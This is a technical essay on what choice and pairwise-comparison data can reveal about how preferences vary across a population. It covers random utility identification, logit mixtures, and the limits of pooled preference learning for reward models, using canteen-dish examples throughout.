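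Under the logit model, choices between pairs of options are enough to predict choices from any menu. This follows from the model's assumptions and no longer holds if the population can contain any mix of rankings.

### Three options: choices are enough

With three dishes, choices from all the menus identify the share holding each ranking. Take curry–pasta–soup. Three rankings put pasta above soup:

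- curry–pasta–soup
- pasta–curry–soup
- pasta–soup–curry

Diners with any of these rankings choose pasta when the menu is pasta and soup. If the canteen adds curry, only those with the ranking curry–pasta–soup switch. Their share of all diners is therefore the share who choose pasta from pasta and soup, minus the share who choose pasta from all three.

For example, if a population's choice frequencies match Elif's, 73.1% choose pasta over soup and 24.5% choose pasta from the full menu. The difference, 48.6%, is the share who rank pasta second and soup last. The Plackett–Luce model assigns this ranking the same probability, but the subtraction works whether or not that model is true. The same method gives the shares for the other five rankings.

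### Four options: choices are not enough

With four dishes, two populations with different rankings can make the same choices from every menu. Peter Fishburn published the standard example in 1998. Half of population 1 ranks the dishes curry–pasta–soup–salad, and the other half ranks them pasta–curry–salad–soup. Half of population 2 ranks them curry–pasta–salad–soup, and the other half ranks them pasta–curry–soup–salad.

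There are eleven menus with at least two dishes.

| Menus | Choices in population 1 | Choices in population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Curry and pasta, alone or with soup, salad or both (4 menus) | half curry, half pasta | half curry, half pasta |
| Curry without pasta, with soup, salad or both (3 menus) | all curry | all curry |
| Pasta without curry, with soup, salad or both (3 menus) | all pasta | all pasta |
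| Soup and salad (1 menu) | half soup, half salad | half soup, half salad |

In both populations, half the diners prefer curry to pasta and half prefer soup to salad. In population 1 these are the same people, and in population 2 they are different people. No single choice reveals a diner's preference on both pairs, because anyone who can have curry or pasta never chooses soup or salad.

Asking each diner to rank all four dishes separates the populations. Diners who put curry first all put salad last in population 1 and soup last in population 2, so asking only for each diner's favorite and least favorite dishes would be enough. Asking for the top two dishes, as second-choice surveys do, would not help, since half of each population would answer "curry, pasta" and half "pasta, curry". Asking diners to rank any three of the dishes would not help either, because choices from menus of those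 three already determine what share of diners holds each ranking of them.

Another solution is to record each person's choices across different menus. In *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) list such panel data among the ways to identify the distribution of rankings. For population 1, recording each diner's choices between curry and pasta and between soup and salad would show that the diners who choose curry are the same ones who choose soup.

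The same mathematics applies to one person whose ranking varies at random from day to day, but then observing her choices over more days doesn't show which preferences go together. Her choice between curry and pasta on Monday and her choice between soup and salad on Tuesday may come from different rankings. A full ranking on a single day would still show which preferences go together.

Yellott's finding that rankings add nothing to choices applies to models in which the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option. Fishburn's populations break those assumptions, because a diner's preference between curry and pasta is tied to her preference between soup and salad.

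### The Block–Marschak conditions

The subtraction for three dishes extends to larger menus. Suppose the analyst wants to know what share of diners rank soup third, above salad but below curry and pasta.

1. Start with the share who choose soup from soup and salad.
2. Subtract the share who still choose soup when curry is added, and the share who still choose it when pasta is added.
3. This subtracts twice the people who choose soup even when both are added, so add their share back once.

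The people left are those who would give up soup for curry and would also give it up for pasta. In general, let P(x, B) be the share of people who choose option x from menu B, and let |B| be the number of options on B. For any menu A that includes x, define

q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |A|) P(x, B),

where the sum covers every menu B that contains all of A, including A itself. If each person follows a ranking, q(x, A) is the share who rank x above everything else in A and below everything outside it.

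Because q(x, A) represents a share of people, the Block–Marschak conditions require it to be at least zero for every menu A and every option x on it. Block and Marschak (1959) showed in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* that any population with fixed rankings satisfies these conditions. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved the converse in 1978, so choice frequencies from all menus fit some distribution of rankings if and only if the conditions hold. According to Saito's *Lecture Note on the Theory of Random Utility Models* (2019), Barberá and Pattanaik later proved the same theorem without knowing of Falmagne's proof.

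One consequence is regularity, which means that adding a dish to the menu never increases the share choosing any of the others. With three dishes, regularity is enough to guarantee that some distribution of rankings fits the choices, but with four it isn't. Suppose 50% of diners choose soup over salad, 30% still choose soup when curry is added, and 30% still choose it when pasta is added instead. Both groups of 30% come from the same 50%, so at least 10% of all diners must be in both. Those diners rank soup above all three other dishes and should choose it from the full menu. If only 5% of diners do, soup's share has fallen with every addition, which regularity allows, but no distribution of rankings fits.

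To see why the conditions are sufficient, suppose each diner removes dishes from the menu in order of preference until none are left. Each ranking is then a route from the full menu to the empty one, and q(x, A) is the share of diners who at some point have exactly the dishes in A left and remove x next. As many diners arrive at each set of remaining dishes as leave it. *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) uses this picture, which comes from a proof by Samuel Fiorini.

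If none of the q values is negative, an analyst can construct a population that fits:

1. Find a route on which every q is positive.
2. Give the corresponding ranking a share equal to the smallest q on that route.
3. Subtract this share from every q on the route, and repeat until every q is zero.

Each round removes at least one positive q, so the process ends. Because the analyst may have several routes to choose from, the resulting population may not be unique.

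Checking these conditions requires data from every menu. When some menus are missing, an analyst can instead check whether the observed frequencies are a weighted average of the choices that individual rankings would produce. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) describes this test.

### What choices do identify

Barberá and Pattanaik's (1986) proof in *Falmagne and the Rationalizability of Stochastic Choices in Terms of Random Orderings* also shows that choices from all menus identify, for each dish and each set of other dishes, the share of people who rank exactly that set above the dish. The choices give no information about people's rankings beyond what follows from these shares, because the shares determine the choices from every menu.

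An analyst can therefore learn how many people rank each dish first, second, third or last. In both of Fishburn's populations, for example, half the diners rank soup third and half rank it last. But the analyst cannot tell from choices how many of the diners who rank soup third, below curry and pasta, prefer curry to pasta.

### Testing whether only one population fits

Some choice frequencies do fit only one population. Turansick gives a test that starts from any population that fits and compares the rankings its members hold, two at a time. Another population fits as well if and only if some two of these rankings:

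- have the same dishes in their top group, for a top group of some size
- order that group differently
- order the remaining dishes differently

The two rankings in population 1 meet all these conditions. Both have curry and pasta on top, in different orders, and they disagree about soup and salad. Every diner's route passes through the point where only soup and salad remain. Half the diners get there by removing curry first and half by removing pasta first. From there, half of all diners remove soup next and half remove salad. The q values show how many diners arrive and leave each way, but not whether those who removed curry first go on to remove soup or salad.

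If half the diners rank the dishes curry–pasta–soup–salad and the other half have the reverse ranking, no other mix of rankings would produce the same choices. The two groups have different top pairs, so there are no rankings that share a top pair and then order the remaining dishes differently. Choices also identify the population's rankings if everyone agrees that curry is best and pasta second, and people disagree only about soup and salad.

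With four or more options, if at least one person holds each possible ranking, more than one population could produce the same choices. Turansick proves that choice data show which rankings exist only when they also show how common each one is. So no amount of choice data could confirm that every possible ranking of four dishes has a supporter.

Data that fit the logit model are always ambiguous in this way when there are at least four options. Suppose all four dishes are equally popular on every menu. The Plackett–Luce model then gives each of the 24 rankings a share of 4.2%, but the same choices are compatible with any share from zero to 8.3% for the ranking curry–pasta–soup–salad. When analysts fit logit utilities to choices and use them to predict full rankings, some of the information in those predictions comes from the model rather than the choices.

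### All the populations that fit

*Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026) describes every population that makes the same choices as a given one. The result uses a swap between equal numbers of people who hold two rankings with the same dishes in their top group. The two sets of people exchange the way they order the remaining dishes. For example, a swap turns population 1 into population 2 if all the diners exchange their preferences between soup and salad.

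Swaps never change a population's choices from any menu. Caradonna and Turansick prove that swaps are also the only source of ambiguity about a population's rankings. If two populations make the same choices from every menu, some finite sequence of swaps turns one into the other.

They illustrate this with voters' preferences over high-speed rail, local buses, congestion charging and bike lanes. Suppose the first column of shares below fits straw polls on every subset of these policies. The other columns show the shares after swapping as many people as possible in each direction.

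| Group | Ranking | Starting share | Fewest suburban commuters | Most suburban commuters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activists | rail, buses, charging, bikes | 25% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Incrementalists | buses, rail, bikes, charging | 25% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Suburban commuters | rail, buses, bikes, charging | 37.5% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Urban commuters | buses, rail, charging, bikes | 12.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

Suburban commuters could make up anywhere from a quarter to five-eighths of the voters, and more straw polls on these four policies would not narrow the range. The range has limits because no group's share can fall below zero. It is easy to calculate here because only the amount swapped is unknown. With more options and more swaps, analysts can find such limits by linear programming.

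Two populations can make the same choices even when no single swap turns one into the other. Suppose a third of people rank six options in the order abcdef, a third baefcd and a third cdbafe. The first two rankings share the top pair a and b, so swapping their orders for the other four options turns them into abefcd and bacdef. The ranking bacdef shares its top four options with cdbafe, so swapping their orders for the last two turns them into bacdfe and cdbaef. The final population, split equally among abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef, makes the same choices as the original. The intermediate ranking bacdef appears in neither population.

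### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

An analyst can also remove the ambiguity by assuming that nobody holds certain rankings. Chambers and Turansick (2024) show in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice* that, for n options, this assumption can guarantee a unique answer only if it allows at most (n−2)2^(n−1) + 2 rankings.

| Options | Possible rankings | Most that an identified model can allow | Share allowed |
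|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 42% |
| 6 | 720 | 130 | 18% |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 | 0.5% |

The limit arises because there can be more unknown ranking shares than independent choice frequencies. With four dishes, the shares of the 24 rankings add up to 1, so 23 of them are free to vary. Choices from all eleven menus give only 17 independent frequencies, and pairs alone give six. Each extra option roughly doubles the number of independent frequencies but multiplies the number of rankings by the new number of options.

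Staying under the limit doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Fishburn's example is ambiguous even though it involves only four rankings, well below the limit of 18. Excluding any one of the four would resolve the ambiguity.

A common assumption is single crossing, which requires an order of the options and an order of the people. Suppose the dishes, from heaviest to lightest, are curry, pasta, soup and salad. Under single crossing, the analyst can line up the diners so that, for every pair of dishes, everyone who prefers the heavier dish stands ahead of everyone who prefers the lighter one. Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu proved in 2017 that at most one such population fits any given set of choices.

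The answer can depend on how the analyst orders the dishes. If the order is by heaviness, only population 1 satisfies single crossing, because its curry lovers also prefer soup to salad. If the order is by price, and salad costs more than soup, only population 2 satisfies it. The choices are the same in both cases, so the assumed order determines which population the analyst infers. Single crossing also allows at most n(n−1)/2 + 1 rankings of n dishes, which is seven for four dishes. Some choice frequencies that satisfy the Block–Marschak conditions don't fit any single-crossing population.

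Caradonna and Turansick propose a weaker condition that also uses an order of the options but always selects exactly one of the populations that fit the polls. If the transport policies are ordered from most to least expensive (rail, buses, bike lanes, congestion charging), their condition selects the population with 62.5% suburban commuters. I would treat this as a convention for reporting one answer, since the population with 25% suburban commuters fits the polls equally well.

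A milder assumption is that everyone prefers an option that is better in every respect. Sher and colleagues prove that choices still don't uniquely determine the population's rankings if the options include at least four of which none is better than another in every respect. Another approach is to assume that the population consists of a few groups, each following its own logit model.

### Rankings of lotteries

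Lotteries can remove the ambiguity if people judge them by expected utility. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that choices among lotteries then identify the whole distribution of utilities in a population. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof for money prizes that uses only pairwise comparisons.

Suppose the prizes are £0, £10 and £20, and each person's utility is scaled to be 0 for the smallest prize and 1 for the largest. The only unknown is each person's utility for £10. People choose £10 for certain over a lottery that pays £20 with probability p and otherwise nothing if that utility is above p. Varying p reveals what share of people have a utility for £10 above each value. With more prizes, each person has several unknown utilities, and comparisons of lotteries reveal the distribution of every weighted sum of them.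 By a standard theorem in probability, these distributions determine how the utilities vary together.

Pairs are enough here because there are infinitely many lotteries to compare, and expected utility severely limits how a person can rank them. Lin shows that the distribution is still identified if expected utility is relaxed so that people give extra weight to disappointing outcomes, as in Gul's 1991 model. Under weighted expected utility, where each prize has a weight that changes how much its probability counts, the distribution is identified with three prizes but not with four or more. Both models are modest departures from expected utility, so an analyst who relies on lotteries needs to know quite precisely how people judge them.

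### Who gains and who loses

The ambiguity doesn't matter to an analyst who wants to know what share of people will choose each dish from a menu already in the data, because every population that fits the data would produce the same shares.

Choices also identify the share of people who would gain or lose from a single change of menu. Sher and colleagues prove that the share who prefer one menu to another equals the share who would choose something found only on the first if they were offered both menus combined. Suppose the canteen replaces a menu of curry and salad with one of pasta and salad. Of the people choosing from all three dishes, those who take pasta would gain from the change, those who take curry would lose and those who take salad would be unaffected. A similar calculation gives the share who hold each ranking of any three menus, but it doesn't always work for four.

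An analyst who needs to know whether the same people lose from several changes may be unable to tell from the population's choices. Suppose a canteen serves curry and pasta on Mondays and soup and salad on Tuesdays, then drops curry and salad. Each cut hurts half the diners. In population 1, the diners who prefer curry lose on Monday and the rest lose on Tuesday, so each diner loses once. In population 2, the diners who prefer curry also prefer salad, so half the diners lose on both days and the other half don't lose at all. The canteen's records of past choices would be the same in both cases.

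A city that designs a policy for suburban commuters faces the same difficulty in estimating how many people would benefit. If the policy was in the straw polls, the city can count its supporters on any menu. If the policy is new and the city expects it to benefit people with the suburban commuters' ranking, the number who would benefit is uncertain. Full rankings from a representative sample of voters would resolve this uncertainty, though they would not show how much each person gains.

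## Separating groups with different utilities

Suppose the canteen's diners belong to a few groups. Everyone in a group has the same utilities and chooses with logit error, but utilities differ between groups. Statisticians call such a population a mixture. The analyst sees all the answers pooled, without names, and wants to recover each group's utilities and its share of the population.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when each group follows a Bradley–Terry model, the pooled comparisons generally don't, so one logit model is not enough to describe them. A mixture also has more unknowns. With four dishes, one group has three utility differences to estimate. Two groups have six, and the share of diners in the first group is a seventh unknown.

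### How much people have to rank

Zhao and Xia study which kinds of data could determine these unknowns. Suppose people rank their top l out of all the options, and also choose from or rank smaller menus of up to m options. If there are no smaller menus, m is 1, and if nobody ranks the full set, l is 0. Zhao and Xia prove that if l + m is less than 2k, some mixtures of k groups cannot be told apart with such data.

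For two groups, l + m must therefore be at least 4. They also prove that four kinds of data that reach this threshold are enough, provided there are at least four options.

| Data | Can they identify any two groups? |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of every pair | no |
| Choices from, or rankings of, menus of up to three | no |
| Top two of all the options | no |
| Favourite of all the options, and every pair | no |
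| Top three of all the options | yes |
| Top two of all the options, and every pair | yes |
| Choices from every menu of two, three and four | yes |
| Rankings of every set of four | yes |

The threshold comes from counting unknowns and frequencies. Suppose the groups differ only in how much they like curry, and everyone finds the other dishes equally good. The analyst then has 2k − 1 unknowns: how much each of the k groups likes curry, and the shares of all but one group. A top-l ranking gives l useful frequencies, one for how often curry comes first, one for second, and so on to place l. Menus of two to m options give one frequency for each size, or m − 1 in total. If l + m is less than 2k, there are fewer frequencies than unknowns, so different mixtures must produce the same data.

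For example, suppose a sixth of the diners in one canteen never take curry, and the rest are four times as likely to take it as any other given dish. In a second canteen, a third of the diners always take curry, and the rest are equally likely to take each dish. The table shows the share of diners who take curry.

| Menu | First canteen | Second canteen |
|---|---|---|
| Curry and one other dish | 66.7% | 66.7% |
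| Curry and two others | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Curry and three others | 47.6% | 50.0% |

"Never" and "always" are limiting cases, because the logit model gives every dish some chance of being chosen, but Zhao and Xia's proof also produces exact examples with finite utilities. The two canteens differ only in choices from the menu of four, and the difference is so small that it would take about 1,800 choices from that menu to reach two standard errors. Data that identify two groups in principle may therefore separate them poorly in a survey of ordinary size.

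Zhao and Xia show that choices from menus of two, three and four dishes are enough to identify two groups. They use the same kind of subtraction that works for three dishes to convert these choices into the frequency of every top-two ranking. Those frequencies, together with the choices from pairs, identify the two groups. With more than four dishes, the analyst works through overlapping sets of four and uses the shared dishes to put all the utilities on one scale.

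Three groups would need at least top-five rankings or menus of six, and four groups would need top-seven rankings or menus of eight. When Zhao and Xia published their results in 2019, nobody knew whether any such data could identify every mixture of three or more groups.

### Most pairs of groups are easier

The results above use a strict standard, under which a single ambiguous mixture is enough for a "no". *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review, contrasts this standard with generic identifiability, which allows exceptions as long as they have measure zero. If someone drew the groups' utilities and shares at random from a continuous distribution, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero.

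By this weaker standard, pairs are often enough. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that comparisons of every pair generically identify two groups if there are at least five options, and that choices from menus of three do so if there are at least four. Counting again suggests why pairs require a fifth option. Four dishes have only six pairs, one fewer than the seven unknowns, whereas five dishes have ten pairs and nine unknowns.

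A system with enough equations can still have more than one solution, so Zhang and colleagues treat the frequencies as a system of polynomial equations. They show that if one suitable example has exactly one solution, apart from swapping the names of the groups, then almost every example does, and they use computer algebra to check an example. Zhao and Xia cite a similar result that full rankings of ten options are almost always enough to identify up to 24 groups.

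The exceptions still matter in practice because real groups may come close to them. The two canteens above are exceptions because their diners agree about everything except curry. A mixture near an exception has a unique solution, but other mixtures fit its data almost as well. The analyst must also know how many groups there are, but a population whose tastes vary continuously does not divide into a definite number of groups.

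### Opposite tastes

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, allow tastes to vary in any way across the population. They describe each option by its features and each person by a taste vector β of weights on those features. For example, a diner might put a weight of 2 on spiciness and −1 on heaviness. The diner's utility for a dish is the sum of the dish's features, each multiplied by the diner's weight on it.

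Suppose half the diners have taste vector β and half have −β. If someone in the first half prefers curry to pasta with probability p, someone in the second half does so with probability 1 − p. The pooled share preferring curry is the average of p and 1 − p, which is always 50%, just as it would be if nobody cared what they ate. This holds for every pair of dishes and every β, so even unlimited comparisons, one from each person, would reveal nothing about β.

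When tastes can vary in any way, this problem is common, even though the example needs exact opposites in equal numbers and so looks like one of Zhang and colleagues' rare exceptions. If 10% of a population has some taste vector and another 10% has its opposite, those 20% contribute an even split to every comparison, as would any other pair of equal and opposite groups that replaced them. If tastes spread continuously around zero, as in a normal distribution, there are always some opposites to replace.

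Choices among three options can reveal opposing tastes that don't show up in choices between two. Suppose a canteen serves a mild, a medium and a hot curry, equally spaced in spiciness. Half the diners like spice and half dislike it just as much. If only two of the curries are offered, the diners split evenly between them, however strong their tastes are. If all three are offered, the medium curry is nobody's favourite, so the stronger people's tastes are, the fewer choose it.

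| Utility gap between neighbouring curries | Split on every pair | Share choosing medium from all three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50–50 | 33.3% |
| 1 | 50–50 | 24.5% |
| 2 | 50–50 | 11.7% |
| 3 | 50–50 | 4.7% |

One menu is still not enough to recover the whole distribution of tastes. The medium curry's share would be 24.5% if every diner had a gap of 1, but also if half were indifferent to spice and the other half had a gap of 1.65. To tell these populations apart, the canteen could double the differences in spiciness. The medium curry's share would then fall to 11.7% in the first population, but only to 18.4% in the second.

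Chidambaram and colleagues take their general result from Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*. One choice per person, from a menu of at least three options, identifies the whole distribution of taste vectors if:

- people choose with logit error, and their utility is a weighted sum of known features
- the options' features can take every combination of values in some region around zero
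- people's tastes are independent of the menus they see
- the distribution of tastes does not have very heavy tails (normal, uniform and exponential distributions all qualify).

The second condition is hard to meet when a language model writes the responses, because nobody can adjust their features one at a time. The third would fail if, for example, people wrote their own prompts and their tastes influenced what they asked.

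Another approach is to ask each person many questions. If the analyst knows how often a person prefers one option to another, the log odds give one linear equation in that person's weights. Enough varied pairs of options determine all the weights, but this takes at least as many pairs as there are features, and a reward model may use thousands.

### A test with simulated personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the advantage of three options over two, using phrases from a personality questionnaire, such as "act wild and crazy". Each phrase had a score on one of five personality traits. They simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person answered one question about either two or three phrases. An algorithm then alternated between estimating how likely each person was to belong to each group and retraining a separate language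 model for each group, with those probabilities as weights. The table gives each method's accuracy in predicting each personality's preferences.

| Method | First personality (30%) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, true groups known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Separate models, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
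| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

As the theory predicts, choices among three helped most with the two opposite personalities. But they provided only a small part of the improvement that would come from knowing the groups, and results for the third personality were slightly better with pairs. A choice among three also contains more information than a choice between two, so some of the improvement might have appeared even if pairs could identify the groups.

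In a second experiment, simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan each answered 32 polling questions, with answer frequencies taken from real surveys. With that many answers per person, pairwise comparisons can reveal groups. But while separate models were more accurate than a single model for everyone by 2.9 percentage points for Britain and 1.3 for Pakistan, they were slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico.

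### Why rankings of four dishes were harder to recover

In Fishburn's example, choices from every menu of four dishes could not reveal whether the same diners preferred curry to pasta and soup to salad. The result for choices among three options is consistent with this because it adds two assumptions.

The first is that features vary. Suppose the choice between curry and pasta depends on spiciness, and the choice between soup and salad depends on warmth. If the canteen can serve only those four dishes, nobody has to choose between soup and salad when curry or pasta is available. If it can invent dishes with any combination of spiciness and warmth, it can vary both features on one menu, so a single choice depends on both of a diner's tastes. It can also create an unlimited number of menus, whereas four dishes give only 17 independent choice frequencies.

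The second assumption is logit error, which gives every option some probability of being chosen in every group. Unlike Fishburn's diners, a diner in a logit mixture who prefers curry sometimes takes soup even when curry is available, and the model specifies exactly how often for each set of utilities.

Both assumptions are about people, and the analyst can't take them for granted. The choices identify the distribution of taste vectors. To infer the share of people with each ranking from that distribution, the analyst also has to assume that the Plackett–Luce model holds within each group.

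### What an even split can mean

Half of all answers favour curry and half favour pasta. The diners could belong to two groups with firm and opposite preferences, but there are other explanations. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three:

- noise, where everyone has the same weak or uncertain preference and answers differently from one occasion to the next
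- lasting disagreement, where some people consistently prefer curry and others consistently prefer pasta
- forced answers, where people have no preference but the question makes them pick one.

Anonymous comparisons show only the overall split, and a lopsided split can also be ambiguous. If 70% choose curry, 40% may prefer it while the other 60% have no preference and toss a coin. Or everyone may have a preference, with 30% firmly preferring pasta.

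Two changes to the survey separate the explanations. The first is to ask some people the same question twice, and the second is to let people say that they have no preference. These are the results for an even split that has only one cause:

| Cause | Two different people disagree | One person gives two different answers | People abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting disagreement | 50% | 0% | 0% |
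| No preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Most real splits will have several causes. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which people disagree with one another, minus the rate at which they contradict themselves, measures lasting disagreement, and that the abstention rate gives the share with no preference. Repeating questions would also help in Chidambaram and colleagues' case of opposite tastes. If each half of the population chooses its preferred dish 88% of the time, people disagree with one another in 50% of cases but contradict themselves in only 21%. The analyst could calculate the size of the utility gap from these rates.

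They tested this on simulated questions with the same pooled splits, each caused by lasting disagreement, noise or forced answers. A rule that used only the pooled answers identified the cause little better than guessing. Repeated answers alone revealed lasting disagreement, but forced answers were still confused with noise. Abstentions alone revealed forced answers, but lasting disagreement was still hard to tell from noise. Using both reliably identified all three causes.

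People may not behave as the model assumes. It assumes that someone with no preference picks either option with equal probability, independently each time. Someone who always ticks the first box would appear to have a firm preference, unless the researcher changes the order of the options. People may also remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement. And some people with a preference may abstain to save effort.

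### What one utility for everyone represents

Most analysts who collect pooled comparisons fit one Bradley–Terry model to all groups together and treat its scores as the population's utility. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, in *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, show that these scores order the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many alternatives it beats. Here, an option's Borda count is its chance of winning a comparison when both the person and the opposing option are drawn at random from the data.

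At the model's best-fitting scores, each option's predicted share of wins equals its actual share. If r(x) is the score of option x, its predicted share is the average of 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))) over the options y that it faces. When all options face opponents drawn from the same distribution, this average is the same increasing function of r(x) for every option, so an option with a higher score must also win more often.

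The Borda count ranks options in order of utility if everyone has the same utilities. If people's utilities differ, it may not, and its ranking can depend on which other options the analyst included. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups and three responses from a language model, but here we can use dishes instead of responses.

| | Group A | Group B | Average utility |
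|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Pasta | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Soup | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Pasta has the highest average utility, but it beats curry in only 50.2% of pooled comparisons because each group almost always picks its own favourite of the two. Against soup, curry wins 57.5% of the time and pasta 52.0%. If curry and pasta appear equally often, pasta scores higher than curry when soup makes up 2% of the options shown, but lower when soup makes up 4%. The order changes even though nobody's utilities have, and more data would not prevent this.

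Shirali and colleagues looked for such reversals in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. They estimated each political group's utilities from its answers, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda order could change in 20% of the questions, and the top option could change in 9%. These figures depend on the model used to infer the utilities. Some questions were also not about preferences between outcomes, such as one about how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase.

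A voting rule also gives people a reason to vote strategically. *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk by Hadfield-Menell, points out that annotators could influence the result by misreporting their preferences. For instance, someone who wants pasta to finish above curry could claim to prefer soup to curry.

### Average utility is out of reach

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover average utility from the same comparisons, or even rank the options by average utility. When the comparisons are anonymous, this is impossible even with only two options and two groups.

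*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows why with an example. Suppose the canteen may replace salad with fish. Fish is better than salad by 1 unit of utility for 70% of diners and much worse for the other 30%.

| How much worse fish is for the 30% | Pooled share preferring fish | Average change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 52.6% | −0.2 |
| 10 units | 51.2% | −2.3 |
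| 100 units | 51.2% | −29.3 |

Once the minority almost always chooses salad, the analyst can't tell from its answers whether it dislikes fish even more strongly. The analyst also can't be sure that the minority exists, because the pooled share would also be 51.2% if every diner preferred fish by 0.05 units. In that case, replacing salad with fish would be a slight improvement, whereas in the last row it does great harm.

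Aouad and colleagues also describe how much weight a single fitted model gives each person when utility depends on features. If the differences in features between paired options are normally distributed, the fitted taste vector points in the direction of a weighted average of everyone's taste vectors. Each person's weight is the average variance of her answers, so people who answer less consistently get more weight. As a result, someone whose tastes are ten times as strong as a fairly decisive person's has hardly more influence.

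All of these results assume that one unit of utility is equal for everyone, but a diner with a larger gap in logit utility may only be answering more carefully. Even if an analyst could recover the average utility, its meaning would depend on whether people's units are comparable.

Knowing more about who answered helps the analyst account for differences in utility. If the same person answers two questions, the analyst can estimate how much utilities vary between people and partly correct the fit. If a member of each group compares the same two options, the analyst can find the average utility gap exactly by using only the comparisons on which all the members agree. Suppose two groups have utility gaps of a and b between curry and pasta. The odds that both members prefer curry, against both preferring pasta, are e^(a+b), so the logarithm of these odds is twice the average gap.

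The disadvantage is that groups with different tastes rarely agree. In Shirali and colleagues' example with the three dishes, A and B would agree about curry and pasta less than 1% of the time. The researchers also trained reward models on the preferences of simulated annotators who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Using only unanimous answers raised the models' agreement with the true average utility from 89.6% to 93.9%. To get those answers, the researchers sampled the three types' preferences repeatedly until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

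### How bad can the chosen option be?

An analyst who can't recover average utility might still choose an option that comes close to the highest average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how close, using a measure called distortion. It is the highest average utility available divided by the average utility of whatever the method chooses, in the worst possible population and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that average utility could be as low as half the highest available.

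Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people compare options with logit error at scale µ, so a larger µ means fewer errors. If each person makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(µ/2) × (1 + e^(−µ))/(1 − e^(−µ)).

The proof uses a population in which choices split evenly within every pair. At a scale of 5, for example, suppose 19.9% of diners give curry a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The remaining diners give curry 0 and every other dish 0.1. The minority's strong preference for curry and the majority's weak preference against it balance out, so about half the answers favour each dish in every pair. Curry has an average utility of 0.20 and every other dish 0.08, but the data don't distinguish curry from the rest.

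The maximal lotteries voting rule achieves the best possible guarantee. It picks an option at random, with probabilities such that no other option would beat the pick more than half the time. Choosing the option with the highest Bradley–Terry score has a weaker guarantee. Its distortion is at most the square of the best possible distortion, and for large µ it is at least about twice the best possible.

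| Scale µ | Chance of preferring utility 1 to utility 0 | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for the Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Random error helps separate groups with different utilities, just as it helped measure utility gaps. When people make almost no errors, a mild preference leads to nearly the same answers as a strong one.

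The Bradley–Terry score can do far worse if the analyst can't always choose the top option. Developers usually train a language model to stay close to its original behaviour, which may rule out some responses. Suppose most comparisons involve a popular response that the model can hardly ever give. The scores of the remaining responses then depend mainly on how often each beats the popular one, and may put them in the wrong order, as soup did with curry and pasta. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion can then grow exponentially with µ, and that it has no limit if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method based on maximal lotteries, keeps the guarantee in the table.

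These worst cases arise in carefully balanced populations. They show what a method can't guarantee, but not how much average utility it loses in a typical population.

### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues respond to the impossibility result by adding the assumption that tastes are symmetric around the average. For every person whose utilities differ from the average in some way, someone else's differ by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The normal distributions that economists commonly use to model tastes have this property.

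Under this assumption, the majority in each pair prefers the option with the higher average utility. If two options have the same average, people split evenly between them by symmetry. Raising one option's average without changing the variation around it can only increase that option's share. The sign estimator therefore does not use the size of each majority, and fits utilities that agree with as many individual answers as possible.

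Shirali and colleagues' example meets the assumption, since the utilities of two equal-sized groups are always symmetric around their average. Majorities prefer pasta to curry and curry to soup, which matches the order of the dishes' average utilities, and including soup in more of the comparisons doesn't change these majorities. The proposal to replace salad with fish does not meet the assumption. A slim majority prefers fish however much the minority dislikes it, so the sign estimator gives the same wrong result as the Bradley–Terry model.

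The estimator recovers the order of average utilities but not the gaps between them. If utility is a weighted sum of features and the features vary continuously, it also recovers the direction of the average taste vector, which gives the relative weights of the features. But its guaranteed error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for most estimators.

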